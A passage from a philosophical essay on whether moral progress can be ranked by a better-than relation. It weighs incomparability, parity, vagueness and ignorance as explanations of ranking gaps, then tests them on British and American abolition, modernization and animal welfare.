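Broome argues that there is no zone in which two states are incomparable, only borderline cases of "better". Suppose we hold B fixed and improve A in small steps, from clearly worse than B to clearly better, and that A and B are incomparable somewhere in the middle. This zone presumably has no sharp upper edge, so at some step it is indeterminate whether A is incomparable with B or already better. At that step B is certainly not better than A. According to Broome's collapsing principle, if B is not better than A, and it is not determinately false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. This contradicts the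 indeterminacy we supposed, so the zone must have a perfectly sharp edge, which is hard to believe of a word like "better".

The collapsing principle has some appeal, because only A has a claim to be the better of the two. But Dorr and colleagues, who agree with Broome that nothing is incomparable, think the principle is false. They imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a statue made from a quantity of bronze, when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier. The same reasoning implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Only some of the crown would then be part of the statue, which is absurd. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against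 value incomparability*, also finds the principle dubious and Broome's argument unconvincing.

Even if Broome's argument fails, vagueness may still be the right explanation. The earlier example shows how vagueness could account for our judgments about small improvements. State X has 7 points of freedom and 5 of solidarity, and Y has 5 and 8. A third state, X+, slightly improves on X, with 7 points of freedom and 5.1 of solidarity.

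| Weight on freedom | X | X+ | Y | Which step fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.05 | 6.50 | The first, because Y is better than X |
| 0.6 | 6.20 | 6.24 | 6.20 | The third, because X+ is better than Y |
| 0.7 | 6.40 | 6.43 | 5.90 | The first and the third |

X+ beats X at all three weights, but at least one step of the argument fails at each weight. If all three weights are acceptable ways of making "better" precise, the three steps are never true together. But the first and third steps are each true at some weight, so neither is definitely false, and it is easy to accept them one at a time. Dorr and colleagues diagnose the small-improvement argument this way. They add that its supporters rarely assert its steps outright, as we would expect if the cases were borderline. Chang, for example, supposes only that we "rationally judge" neither career to be better.

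Chang replies that vagueness feels different. If someone is borderline bald, we can decide whether to call him bald, and nothing important depends on the choice. But an arbitrary decision wouldn't settle a disagreement about whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the better artist. This seems even more plausible for societies. A person who lost his language and his land in the relocation would not accept that "better" is a vague word we can make precise however we like.

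Dorr and colleagues respond with a chain of careers that alternates between two professions and gradually improves from terrible to splendid, with each career hard to rank against the next. At every step we are inclined to deny that one career is good and the next isn't. But if we deny this at every step, the terrible career and the splendid one must either both be good or both not be good. The word "good" is plainly vague here, yet whether a career is good is as serious a question as whether it is better than another. They are right that a serious disagreement can concern a vague word, but Chang's objection still counts against anyone who would settle such disagreements by stipulation.

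### Ignorance

The ranking may also be complete but only partly known to us. Jamieson's example, in which we are "clueless" about how C compares with A and B, describes this kind of ignorance rather than incomparability.

Chang argues that ignorance can't explain every gap. Goodman repeats her example of someone who tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and wants to know only which tastes better to her. She seems to have all the relevant information but may still judge that neither tastes better. Whipped cream would improve the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet, so the two are not equal either.

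The example is less persuasive than it seems, because people can be unsure even about their own enjoyment. It is also a poor guide to moral states, because a diner has some authority over what tastes good to her, but nobody has that authority over whether sixteenth-century Holland was morally better than the Netherlands today. We lack many facts about how people lived then, and we may be wrong about how much each standard matters.

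A gap in the ranking may therefore reflect ignorance of the facts or ignorance of the correct weights. A historian who discovers how servants lived in sixteenth-century Holland may close a gap that came from missing facts. If we don't know the correct weights, more historical evidence won't help, and we would need better moral arguments. Ignorance of the weights is hard to distinguish from incomparability, because people who have considered every argument may remain undecided in either case. Szpilrajn's theorem implies that any consistent partial ranking can be extended to a complete one, so we can't tell from the gaps alone whether the states are incomparable.

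### The case for completeness

Dorr and colleagues argue that ordinary comparatives, including "better", never leave such gaps, a principle they call Comparability. It covers only things to which the comparison applies, so they needn't say whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two. They also assume that every statement, even a vague one, is either true or not.

Their first argument comes from inferences that people make without hesitation. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is better. If papers could be incomparable, this inference would be unsafe, because the first statement could be true and the second false. People don't draw such conclusions from every negative statement, since nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor. Dorr and colleagues concede that the inference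 about the papers is less compelling when it begins "It is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's". The longer wording should mean the same thing, so the evidence is weaker than their main examples suggest.

Their second argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which says that if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. Suppose we lower a clarinettist's salary by ten dollars at a time until the career is no longer good. Anyone persuaded by the small-improvement argument should expect some law career to be incomparable with both the last good clarinet career and the first one that isn't good. But the law career is comparable with one of them, because if it is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the clarinet career that is.

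A defender of incomparability could say that gaps never cross the line between good and not good. Dorr and colleagues reply that gaps would then also have to stop at "very good", "extremely good" and every other such line. That would leave little room for gaps, and it would not explain why weighing pay against artistic freedom should stop being difficult at these lines.

This affects the earlier suggestion of adding a threshold to a partial order. In the first example of freedom and solidarity, we marked Z (1 and 3) as acceptable and X (2 and 1) as unacceptable, but did not rank them against each other. That conflicts with a version of Strong Monotonicity on which every acceptable state is better than every unacceptable one.

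*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable values. The threshold also suggests a reply. Suppose a state counts as acceptable if it has at least two points of solidarity, however much freedom it has. Z passes this test and X doesn't, but X has more freedom. The definition of a preorder doesn't require us to rank Z above X. Whether we should depends on whether a minimum of solidarity matters enough to outweigh X's extra freedom. With the word "good" itself, however, if I am good and you are not, I seem better than you, and that intuition is hard to dismiss.

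Even if Dorr and colleagues are right that "better" leaves no pair unranked, we can still use an incomplete relation. They accept that logicians can define "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", which leaves many pairs of statements unranked, but they deny that this is a genuine comparative. They take a similar view of "at least as edifying and entertaining", which leaves two books unranked if one is more edifying and the other more entertaining. Dominance is the same kind of relation, since it means "at least as free and at least as solidary", so its gaps are not evidence that "morally better" has gaps. But if "morally better" has none, dominance captures only part of what it means.

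In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability, and acknowledge that opponents may treat these as more reasons to reject it. Together, their arguments are a good reason not to assume that every hard case involves incomparability. But they don't provide a way to rank any particular hard case, so someone who accepts completeness still has to leave X and Y unranked until there is a reason to prefer one of the weights.

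### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz develops Joshua Gert's idea that a claim about value is a claim about which preferences are rational. One state is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it. We can then define the other relations without taking parity as basic.

| Relation between x and y | Rational attitudes |
|---|---|
| x is better than y | We must prefer x |
| x and y are equally good | We must be indifferent |
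| x and y are on a par | We may prefer x, and we may prefer y |
| x and y are incomparable | We may neither prefer one nor be indifferent |

Indifference here is a definite attitude, unlike a gap, which is the lack of any attitude that ranks the two states. Someone indifferent between two states will prefer a slightly improved version of either to the other, while someone with a gap need not. For each pair of states x and y, there are four possibilities: preferring x, preferring y, being indifferent, and having a gap. Any combination of one or more may be rationally permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible cases. The table lists the main ones.

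Gert represents each item by the range of strengths that a rational preference for it might have. Rabinowicz thinks this is unsuitable because the ranges can fail to show that a small improvement must be preferred. Suppose X+ is slightly better than X, and we may rationally value X at anything from 3 to 7 and X+ at anything from 3.1 to 7.1. The ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from them that everyone must prefer X+ to X. Rabinowicz instead looks for what all the rationally permissible orderings have in common. If the two permissible orderings, from best to worst, are X+, X, Y and Y, X+, X, both rank X+ above X, but they disagree about Y, so X+ and X are each on a par with Y.

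This has the same structure as the intersection order, except that the individual orderings may also contain gaps. If each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 represents a permissible preference, then X and Y are on a par, and it is not a mistake to prefer either one.

Suppose we may prefer x to y or be indifferent between them, but may not prefer y. Every permissible ordering then ranks x at least as high as y, but not every one ranks y at least as high as x, so x is at least as good as y but not vice versa. By the usual definition that makes x strictly better, but by Rabinowicz's it doesn't, because we may be indifferent. He seems willing to accept this, while Dorr and colleagues count it as a reason to reject his analysis. Anyone building an order has to choose between the two definitions, and the usual one counts some changes as improvements even though a reasonable person may be indifferent to them.

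Rabinowicz also mentions preferences we have the wrong kind of reason to hold. If a tyrant threatened to destroy a village unless we preferred his regime to a democracy, we would have an excellent reason to prefer it, but that would not make his regime any better. The definitions work only if we can set aside such reasons without already relying on the idea of "better". This is a problem if we want the model to explain what value is. It matters less if we only want to represent value relations, since we can then start from the preferences we take to be reasonable.

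### What happens to the order

All the explanations are compatible with the same list of ranked pairs. They disagree about what the unranked pairs represent.

| Explanation | Formal structure | Is either state at least as good as the other? | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Incomplete preorder | No | Only a change in one of the states |
| Parity | Incomplete preorder with a fourth relation | No | Only a change in one of the states |
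| Vagueness | Set of admissible complete orders | Yes, but it is indeterminate which | A more precise use of "better" |
| Ignorance | One complete order, partly unknown | Yes, but we don't know which | More facts or better moral arguments |

The third column affects whether there is a best state. Among finitely many states, a complete order always has a greatest item. So if our gaps come from ignorance, one of the available reforms is at least as good as all the others, and it makes sense to look for it. If the gaps are vague, each admissible order has a greatest item, but it may differ between orders. If two reforms are incomparable or on a par and nothing is better than either, there is no greatest item.

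Ignorance is also the only explanation that gives probabilities an obvious role. A historian might be 70% confident that one society was better than another and expect new evidence to change that figure. Someone who is sure that the societies are incomparable should assign zero probability to either being better.

If neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds, the preorder doesn't record whether x and y are on a par or incomparable, so we have to mark the difference separately. Unlike equality, parity isn't transitive. In Goodman's example, pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. We therefore can't use parity to group items into classes, as we did with equally good societies. Carlson's *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* shows that we can define parity using only "better than", given some plausible assumptions. If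 those assumptions hold for moral states, we don't need to add parity as a basic relation after all.

For most purposes it is safest to begin with the incomplete preorder, because it records what we have established without committing us to an explanation of the gaps. We can then note the likely reason for each gap. These reasons may well differ within a single order, since one gap might result from missing records and another from a conflict between freedom and solidarity.

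### Gains and losses in moral progress

Musschenga and Meynen distinguish three things people might mean when they call the gains and losses of a change incommensurable. The first is that the states before and after the change are incomparable in the relevant respect, such as freedom. The second is that a gain in one value cannot make up for a loss in another. The third is that the two values have no common unit of measurement.

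Only the first of these directly describes a gap, and Andersson points out that a mixture of gains and losses isn't enough to create one. If a badminton player improves, gets tendonitis and plays worse, then recovers and improves again, we can still compare her skill today with her skill when she started, because her gains and losses combine into a definite level. A gap is more likely if freedom has several dimensions, such as freedom of speech and freedom of religion, and nothing in the concept determines how to combine them.

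Andersson thinks the second meaning reduces to the first, because values fail to substitute for one another when we have no way to combine them. But he notes that we can sometimes rank states overall even when their values don't substitute for one another. Suppose we hold that no economic gain can make up for the loss of a human life. We could then rank societies by the number of lives lost and use wealth only to break ties. This ranks every pair, although wealth never compensates for a death. So in the Amazon case, we can't infer a gap in the ranking just because oil revenue is no substitute for a way of life. We might think the loss so serious that the relocation made things worse overall.

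The lack of a common unit is the least threatening of the three. It is a problem only when the standards conflict, because we then need a way to weigh them.

### Does a gap mean there was no progress?

Andersson first replied to Egonsson that a gap means either there has been no progress or it is indeterminate whether there has been any. Whether this is right depends on what explains the gap.

Andersson's reply works well for three of the explanations. If the states are incomparable or on a par, there has been neither overall progress nor overall decline. If "better" is vague, it is indeterminate whether there has been progress. But if we can't rank the states because we lack information, there may have been a great deal of progress that we haven't recognised. A historian who can't rank two centuries for lack of records should say that she doesn't know, not that nothing improved. Many gaps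 in historical rankings have this cause, so we have to look for an explanation before we apply the reply.

We also have to apply it to the right pair of states, because a series of changes can be a determinate improvement or decline even when no single change is. Suppose a society moves from X to Y, and a generation later from Y to X+. With weights from 0.4 to 0.7, neither move is a determinate improvement. But X+ is better than X at every weight in that range, so the society has made progress over the whole period. If it had instead moved from X+ to Y and then to X, it would have got worse overall, though neither move would have been a determinate decline.

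Andersson also suggests asking a narrower question, such as one about personal freedom instead of freedom as a whole. He bases this on H. P. Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. But narrowing the question makes it too easy to get the answer we want. When two states form a gap because their standards conflict, each is better on at least one standard, so the change was progress in one narrower respect and a decline in another. The government can point to the country's welfare and the displaced people to the life they have lost, and both will be right. We can avoid picking the respect that suits us by choosing the respects before we look at the results, or by reporting all of them.

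Andersson admits that neither suggestion answers Rønnow-Rasmussen's case of the expensive hobby and the gift to charity. He regards this as a problem for ethics in general, not for the idea of moral progress in particular. That is a fair reply, but someone who has to choose between the hobby and the gift still has no answer.

Andersson expects people who believe in several basic values to be untroubled by narrow verdicts. Martha Nussbaum, for example, lists ten central capabilities that people need for a good life, and he takes her view to imply that we can measure progress only in one capability at a time. He grants that every capability will sometimes improve together, and then we can call the change an overall improvement.

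## Testing the order on abolition and on disputed historical changes

Most people regard the end of slavery as a clear moral improvement, so an order that couldn't rank it would be of little use. Abolition in the British colonies is a hard test because Parliament also paid the slaveholders, made most of the freed people work for them without wages for another four years, and later let planters bring in indentured labourers from India.

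### The 1833 Act and what followed

In 1807 Parliament banned the slave trade but not slavery. About 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies when the ban took effect (Baker, 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*). Abolitionists expected the ban to improve conditions and gradually end slavery, but by 1823 they could see that conditions had not improved. They began a new campaign for gradual emancipation, led in the Commons by Thomas Fowell Buxton. In the winter of 1831–2 about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica revolted, and reports of how brutally the authorities suppressed them led to calls in Parliament for immediate emancipation. More than 200 candidates who had pledged to support it won seats in the 1832 election.

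The Act became law on 28 August 1833. According to the Irish Statute Book's text of the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833*, it abolished slavery in the colonies from 1 August 1834 but made enslaved people aged six or over "apprenticed labourers". Whoever would have been entitled to their labour under slavery remained entitled to it until, at the latest, 1840 for field workers and 1838 for everyone else. According to Milestone Documents' *Act for the Abolition of Slavery throughout the British Colonies*, the Act excluded parts of the empire, including the territories of the East India Company.

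The Act also let the Treasury borrow £20 million to compensate the slaveholders. Baker puts this sum at 40% of government spending in 1833, and Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts it at about 5% of GDP. The freed people received nothing. A University College London project has documented awards to 46,000 slaveholders, according to a submission to the REF, Britain's assessment of university research.

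Parliament ended apprenticeship early, on 1 August 1838, after a petition campaign. Discovering Bristol's *The end of slavery* puts the number of people freed at 750,000. Historic UK's *The Abolition of Slavery In Britain* puts it at about 800,000, including people in South Africa and Canada.

Sugar planters had already started looking for other workers. The National Archives' *A new system of slavery* describes how John Gladstone, who owned plantations in British Guiana, got permission to bring labourers from India on five-year contracts. Of the 419 who landed in May 1838, 38 had died and 70 were sick a few months later. An inspection of one of Gladstone's estates produced reports of flogging and salt rubbed into wounds. The Colonial Secretary, Lord John Russell, suspended the scheme in 1840 because he feared "a new system of slavery", but the planters' arguments prevailed within four years.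 The National Archives' *Indian indentured labour* estimates that more than 500,000 people went to the British West Indies under indenture between 1834 and the First World War.

### Norm, law and life

We can rank abolition as a change in norms, in law or in the state of the world, and these three don't improve at the same rate.

The preamble to the Act calls it "just and expedient" to free the slaves, but also refers to the owners' "Right" to their services and promises compensation for its loss. So Parliament had given up the mistaken view that a person may own another, but kept the related mistake that ending ownership wrongs the owner. If we compare norms by their mistakes, the new norm is better than the old one because it corrects an error without adding any, though it is still a long way from correct.

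The law of apprenticeship was also better than the law of slavery. An employer could still sell the right to a person's labour, but not in a way that separated a family. Field workers owed no more than 45 hours a week. Employers could no longer punish workers themselves, and the special magistrates who took over this power could not have women whipped. Apprentices could buy their release even if the employer objected. Apprenticeship was at least as good as slavery on each of these points and better on most, so it dominates slavery as a legal institution.

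Life on the plantations improved less than the law did. The Understanding Slavery Initiative describes ten-hour days, new jails equipped with treadmills, and continued flogging of apprentices, including women. Discovering Bristol concludes that apprentices were not much better off than before. If we rank states of the world, the large improvement therefore came in 1838, not 1834.

Even the change from apprenticeship to freedom in 1838 fails a strict dominance test. The 1833 Act required employers to supply apprentices with food, clothing, lodging and medicine, and free workers had no such guarantee. UNB Libraries' *An Act for terminating the Apprenticeship of the Praedial Labourers* shows how one island tried to soften the change. Estates could not evict workers before 1 November 1838, except for misconduct, and had to go on supporting the infirm. After that date a healthy worker could lose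 their home. If guaranteed support is one of our standards, freedom does worse on it than apprenticeship, so dominance leaves the two unranked. The intersection order ranks freedom higher unless we admit a weighting that gives guaranteed support nearly all the weight.

| Change | Norm | Law | State of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery to apprenticeship | Better | Better | Slightly better at most |
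| Apprenticeship to freedom | Better | Better, except on guaranteed support | Much better |
| Slavery to freedom with indenture | Better | Better | Better, but with new victims |

The last row needs an argument, because Jamieson doubts that we would call a brief improvement moral progress if it was a necessary step towards something much worse. Suppose we count a year of indenture as no better than a year of slavery. If 500,000 people each served five years, they did 2.5 million years of forced labour. With 750,000 people enslaved, slavery would have produced as much in less than three and a half years. Some labourers served more than one term, and planters sent others to colonies outside the West Indies, but even if we triple the total, slavery would have matched it in ten years. Abolition therefore reduced forced labour overall unless slavery would soon have ended anyway. This doesn't excuse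 what happened to the labourers from India, who were harmed as a result of a reform that freed other people.

### The owners' loss

Economists often count a change as an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses, so that they don't have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. This rule doesn't rank abolition as an improvement, because the slaveholders lost by it.

The slaveholders made this complaint themselves. The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* quotes a slaveholder who asked whether it was just that "the unfortunate proprietor should be the only sufferer". John Peterson, president of the governing council of St Vincent, argued that the compensation was too small to cover mortgaged estates and the future cost of employing labourers.

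Full compensation wouldn't have satisfied the rule either, because the taxpayers who provided the money would have been the losers. The Treasury didn't clear the last of the debt until 2015. Some economists use a weaker rule, which asks only whether the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers. Here, that means asking whether enslaved people valued their freedom enough to buy it from the people who held them. Apprenticeship came close to making them do so, since they had to give unpaid labour in exchange for part of it.

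The rule also fails in the other direction. If a free society enslaves some of its members, the new slaveholders gain, so the rule doesn't rank the change as a decline. It protects whatever people happen to hold at the start. If we start instead from everyone's right to their own labour, the slaveholders owe compensation for every year of work they took.

Many other standards rank abolition as an improvement. Rawls's principles do because they put equal basic liberties first. Both of Macklin's principles do because abolition showed more sensitivity to suffering and more recognition of people's dignity. A standard based on total welfare does too, even if we count the owners' loss in full. About sixteen people were freed for every slaveholder who received an award, so total welfare would have fallen only if the average owner lost more than sixteen times as much as the average freed person gained.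 That is hard to believe when the gain included control over one's own body, family and time.

But whether abolition raised total welfare depends on how many people gained or lost, and by how much. If a few enslaved people had made a great many owners rich, total welfare might have been higher under slavery, yet most of us would still think abolition an improvement. This is a reason to give the owners' lost profits no weight. Those profits came from controlling other people, which nobody is entitled to do, just as a thief is not entitled to compensation for returning stolen goods.

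An owner who became destitute is a different case, because destitution is bad for anyone. But the payments were based on the kind of work the enslaved people did and their estimated cash value rather than on need, so an owner received more for having held more people.

In the British case, abolition counts as an improvement whether we give the owners' profits full weight, a little weight or none, so we can rank it without first deciding how much the profits should count. The argument would be circular if it depended on ignoring the profits on the grounds that slavery is wrong.

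We have to exclude some views. Jamieson mentions passages in which Nietzsche seems to accept greater misery for the many so that a few can make art. If we admitted a ranking like that, and slavery really did support great art, the intersection order would leave abolition unranked. Any method that requires all standards to agree will fail to rank abolition as an improvement if we admit every standard that anybody has held.

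### Abolition as moral learning

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how we can tell that a change in norms was progress without assuming the answer we prefer. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes evaluating the process that produced the change, and uses the history of abolition as an example. If people changed their norms through learning, we have reason to believe the new norms are better. She describes two ways of learning: reducing bias and trying out different ways of living.

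In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson discusses the French philosopher Condorcet, who published an attack on slavery in 1781, as an example of bias. She notes that he wanted equal rights for women at once but was willing to leave most slaves in slavery for decades, partly so that slaveholders wouldn't lose their fortunes. He thought both groups were being denied their rights, and Anderson sees no good reason for treating them so differently.

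She thinks argument alone rarely corrects this kind of bias because powerful people can ignore arguments, so others have to disrupt their lives and hold them to account. Musschenga and Meynen, drawing on Jamieson's work, report that after Parliament rejected an abolition bill in 1791, campaigners linked sugar to the suffering of the people who produced it, and at least 300,000 people boycotted sugar. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises Anderson's account of John Newton, a former slave-ship captain. Newton had no scruples about the slave trade while he worked in it, and looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it.

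The second way of learning is more like an experiment. Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were better off than northern workers, because owners looked after them when the price of cotton fell. Anderson replies that slaves steadily escaped to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. This also answers the earlier worry about guaranteed support, because people who knew what slavery offered, including the food and lodging, took great risks to get away from it.

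Two British policies were experiments of this kind. Abolitionists predicted that banning the slave trade would improve the lives of people already enslaved, but it didn't. Parliament then tried apprenticeship, and ended it two years early for field workers after campaigners inspected the colonies and reported their findings. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, adds that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of free labour and won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for.

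By contrast, the government brought back indenture after investigators had exposed the abuses and Russell had acted on the evidence. It changed its mind mainly because planters needed workers and the scheme's defenders promised better regulation, while the labourers had little say. On Anderson's account, this reversal gives us much less reason to think that the later policy was better.

Anderson's account gives us evidence for a ranking but doesn't define "better". We also can't apply it without some idea of whose testimony should count, since slaveholders also had experience of slavery and said that it worked well. Her best evidence avoids this difficulty, because even the slaveholders could see that people were escaping from slavery to freedom.

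Kitcher also uses abolition as one of his main examples, and thinks moral progress comes from conversation that includes everyone affected. In *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, a review of Kitcher's book, Kellogg (2022) lists the eleven principles of Kitcher's procedure. The first is that a situation calls for attention if some people resent the moral rules that permit it. Enslaved people plainly resented the rules that permitted slavery, and their owners could not have dismissed that resentment in a conversation that required sympathy with everyone.

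The conversation that Kitcher's procedure calls for never took place. One of the commentators in his book objects that much moral progress came about because the oppressed eventually seized some power from their rulers. The Jamaican revolt supports this objection, since some members of Parliament wanted immediate emancipation to avoid further bloodshed. Kitcher can reply that his procedure is a standard for judging changes, not a description of how they happened. He thinks past progress would have been faster and steadier if people had used such a method. Kellogg finds both accounts incomplete because neither explains how people's settled habits and preferences change during a conflict.

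Apprenticeship, like votes for women in local elections, is a problem for Kitcher's requirement that a change must last. Parliament abandoned apprenticeship after four years, so by his standard the move from slavery to apprenticeship was not progress, although the law had improved. A better-than relation can record that move as an improvement and the end of apprenticeship as a further one.

Historians also disagree about why abolition happened. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the start of the British campaign in the late 1780s to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Buchanan and Powell accept that economic interests may have played a part, but think abolition also depended on moral appeals against strong self-interested opposition. *Emancipation to Indenture* makes it harder to explain British policy by planters' interests alone, since planters lost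 the slave trade in 1807, slavery in 1834, apprenticeship in 1838 and tariff protection in 1846. As with Caracalla's edict, the motives affect whether people's moral capacities improved, but not how we rank the states before and after.

### Emancipation in the United States

American slavery ended through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. It is therefore important to distinguish comparing the country before and after emancipation from comparing the whole course of events, including the war, with some other course.

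Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) use an economic model to make the first comparison. They estimate that emancipation raised the welfare of enslaved people by roughly 1,200%, lowered the welfare of free workers by 0.7% and eliminated slaveholders' profits. Emancipation therefore breaks the rule that nobody may lose, even if we ignore the slaveholders. The free workers' loss is harder to dismiss as the end of an unjust privilege, but it is very small. If each free worker started with 100 points of welfare, and there were ten free workers for every enslaved person (more than there really were), the ten would lose 7 points in total. An enslaved person who started with only 1 point would gain 12.

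Hornbeck and Logan (2023), in *One Giant Leap*, also find a large overall gain from emancipation, equivalent to raising American productivity by 4% to 35%. Earlier economists had mostly counted what slavery produced, but Hornbeck and Logan also count the losses it imposed on enslaved people. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarizing their work, calls slavery "not only theft, but inefficient theft", because the owners gained much less than the enslaved people lost.

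The two teams disagree about output. Allen and colleagues estimate that GDP rose by 9.1%, because many freed people moved north and into manufacturing and services, while Hornbeck and Logan think output fell. Until economists settle this, we can't rank emancipation by output alone, but we can rank it by welfare, because both teams find that the gains were much larger than the losses.

The second comparison includes the war. The National Review quotes Hornbeck and Logan's calculation that the economic gains from emancipation exceeded the estimated costs of the war. If that is right, and if we accept putting a price on the deaths, the war followed by freedom was better than continued slavery. It may still have been much worse than emancipation without a war. An order of states can't represent this difference, because two histories that end in the same state get the same rank. The Confederate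 states seceded and fought to protect slavery, so its defenders bear much of the responsibility for the war's harms. Treating those harms simply as a consequence of emancipation is therefore misleading.

Convict leasing complicates the result as well as the path. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 banned slavery except as a punishment for crime. Southern states then hired out prisoners, most of them Black, to plantations, mines and railways, and Alabama did so until 1928. A company that leased a prisoner lost no investment if he died, so some prisoners may have been worse off than they would have been as slaves. But leasing held only a small fraction as many people as slavery had. It made the society of 1880 worse than it would otherwise have been, but not worse than the society of 1860.

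The dates we choose determine whether leasing belongs to the result or to the path. If we compare 1860 with 1880, leasing is part of the later state and lowers its rank. If we compare 1860 with 1950, leasing appears in neither state, and we count the people who suffered under it only if we compare histories. We should therefore give the dates with any verdict on emancipation and separately report the harm done between them.

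### Modernization

Modern societies are often said to have more individual freedom and less community than the societies they replaced. The people who lost out in this change have a stronger complaint than the slaveholders did. Traditional communities lost power over their members, such as a husband's legal power over his wife, and we can discount that loss for the same reason we discount the slaveholders' profits. But they also lost shared work, close ties between neighbours and help in hard times, which people were entitled to value.

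The first difficulty is that "modernization" covers too many changes. Religious toleration, votes for women, the growth of cities and the decline of village life happened at different times, and some could have happened without the others. Religious toleration would be easy to rank on its own. Musschenga and Meynen make the related point that we can't adopt the moral life of sixteenth-century Holland while keeping modern comfort, safety and welfare, because moral changes come with economic and technological ones. That is a good reason not to treat the comparison as a choice between two available societies, but it doesn't prevent us from ranking them.

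Even when comparing two particular societies, we have to decide what counts as community. A modern Dutch citizen may hardly know their neighbours but helps pay, through taxes, for the care of millions of strangers. The decline in community since the sixteenth century may be small if that counts, and is probably large if only personal ties do. However, we have little systematic evidence about how lonely or well supported people were then.

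We can test how much this matters by changing the scores while keeping the same range of weights on freedom, from 0.4 to 0.7. Suppose a traditional society has 2 points of freedom and 8 of community, and a modern one has 8 points of freedom.

| Community in the modern society | Weight at which the two are equal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | Unranked |
| 5 | 0.33 | The modern society is better |

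If the modern society has 3 points of community, the traditional one is ahead at a weight of 0.4 on freedom (5.6 against 5.0) and behind at 0.7 (3.8 against 6.5). People who value freedom differently then disagree about the ranking. If the modern society has 5 points, it is ahead at every weight we admit, so people agree on the ranking even though they still value freedom differently. Whether the two societies are comparable can therefore depend on how much community survived, which is a historical question.

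Some of the disagreement would remain even if we knew every fact. Musschenga and Meynen's introduction summarises work by Christen, Narvaez and Gutzwiller, who describe two standards for judging modern life. The first takes small bands of hunter-gatherers as its baseline and emphasises generosity and sharing, so much of modern life counts as a decline. The second is how well people deal with the growing number of temptations and possible wrongs in a complex society. Modern people may do badly by the first standard and well by the second, and it is hard to see what discovery would show that only one of them matters.

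The gap over modernization has several sources. We should first break the change into parts and rank the ones we can. Then we should define what we mean by community and find out what happened to it. Only the cases that remain unranked after this are good candidates for a real conflict of values.

### The treatment of animals

Buchanan and Powell list better treatment of some non-human animals among apparent improvements. The word "some" is important because not all animals have benefited. Buxton, who led the campaign against slavery in the Commons, also helped found Britain's main society for preventing cruelty to animals in 1824. Since then, many countries have banned baiting and other forms of cruelty, and many more people have come to think that animal suffering matters. But over the same period, farmers have moved billions of animals into sheds and cages. People now kill more than 80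 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, compared with fewer than 10 billion in the early 1960s.

Much of the apparent conflict between gain and loss in the case of animals comes from comparing different things. If animals matter, moral beliefs about them have improved. The law has also improved, though more for pets and some working animals than for farmed animals. Both improvements are compatible with the claim that farmed animals live worse lives than before, just as a law against child labour can be an improvement even if most of the children end up in more dangerous work.

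If we rank only states of the world, by how much animals suffer in them, the later state is probably worse. About ten times as many animals are killed each year as in the early 1960s, so total suffering has risen unless the average animal now suffers about 90% less over its life. Chickens are now slaughtered younger, which could reduce the suffering in each life, but crowding and very fast growth increase it. Showing a 90% fall would take a great deal of evidence.

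We still don't know how much a chicken or a fish can suffer. People also disagree about values. Some think animals matter very little, and others think that a large number of lives worth living can outweigh some suffering. Cheap meat also benefits people. Someone who ranks whole societies must weigh all of this, and may find no answer. But someone who asks only whether animals are treated better than they were should not call the two periods incomparable merely because public concern has grown. For most farmed animals, the best-supported answer is that their treatment has got worse, which again shows that judging by present values need not favour the present.

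### Is abolition too easy?

Almost everyone today agrees that abolition was an improvement, so an order that ranks it as one may only reflect our existing opinion. The problem is worse if we also used abolition to choose the standards or their weights.

Ranking abolition as an improvement is weak evidence that an order is correct, but failing to do so is strong evidence that something is wrong with it. The rule that nobody may lose fails this test because slaveholders lost from abolition, even though the rule looks uncontroversial. Dominance over every person's interests fails for the same reason. Total welfare passes, but only because of how many people were enslaved and how much slaveholders profited. Those facts might have been different, which is a reason to supplement total welfare with a standard that protects basic rights.

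We also have evidence beyond the agreement of today's judges. People in the 1830s disagreed about slavery, but the 60,000 who rebelled in Jamaica rejected it without needing our values. People at the time could also have made Anderson's comparison of who ran away and who didn't. An order based on such evidence reflects more than what later generations came to think.

A better test is to ask about parts of the history that people still dispute, such as whether abolitionists should have accepted the 1833 Act or held out for immediate emancipation. If we leave the money aside and assume that a year of apprenticeship was a quarter of the way from a year of slavery to a year of freedom, then the six years of apprenticeship the Act planned for field workers would be as bad for them as four and a half years of slavery followed by freedom. Holding out was better for them only if full emancipation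 would have come within four and a half years of August 1834.

Apprenticeship actually lasted four years, so in hindsight the figure falls to three. Nobody knows whether Parliament would have acted by then. The order ranks both courses above continued slavery, but it can't rank them against each other without an estimate of the delay. This gap in the ranking comes from a missing fact, so today's agreement that slavery was wrong doesn't close it.

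## Collecting the order from people's judgments and historical texts

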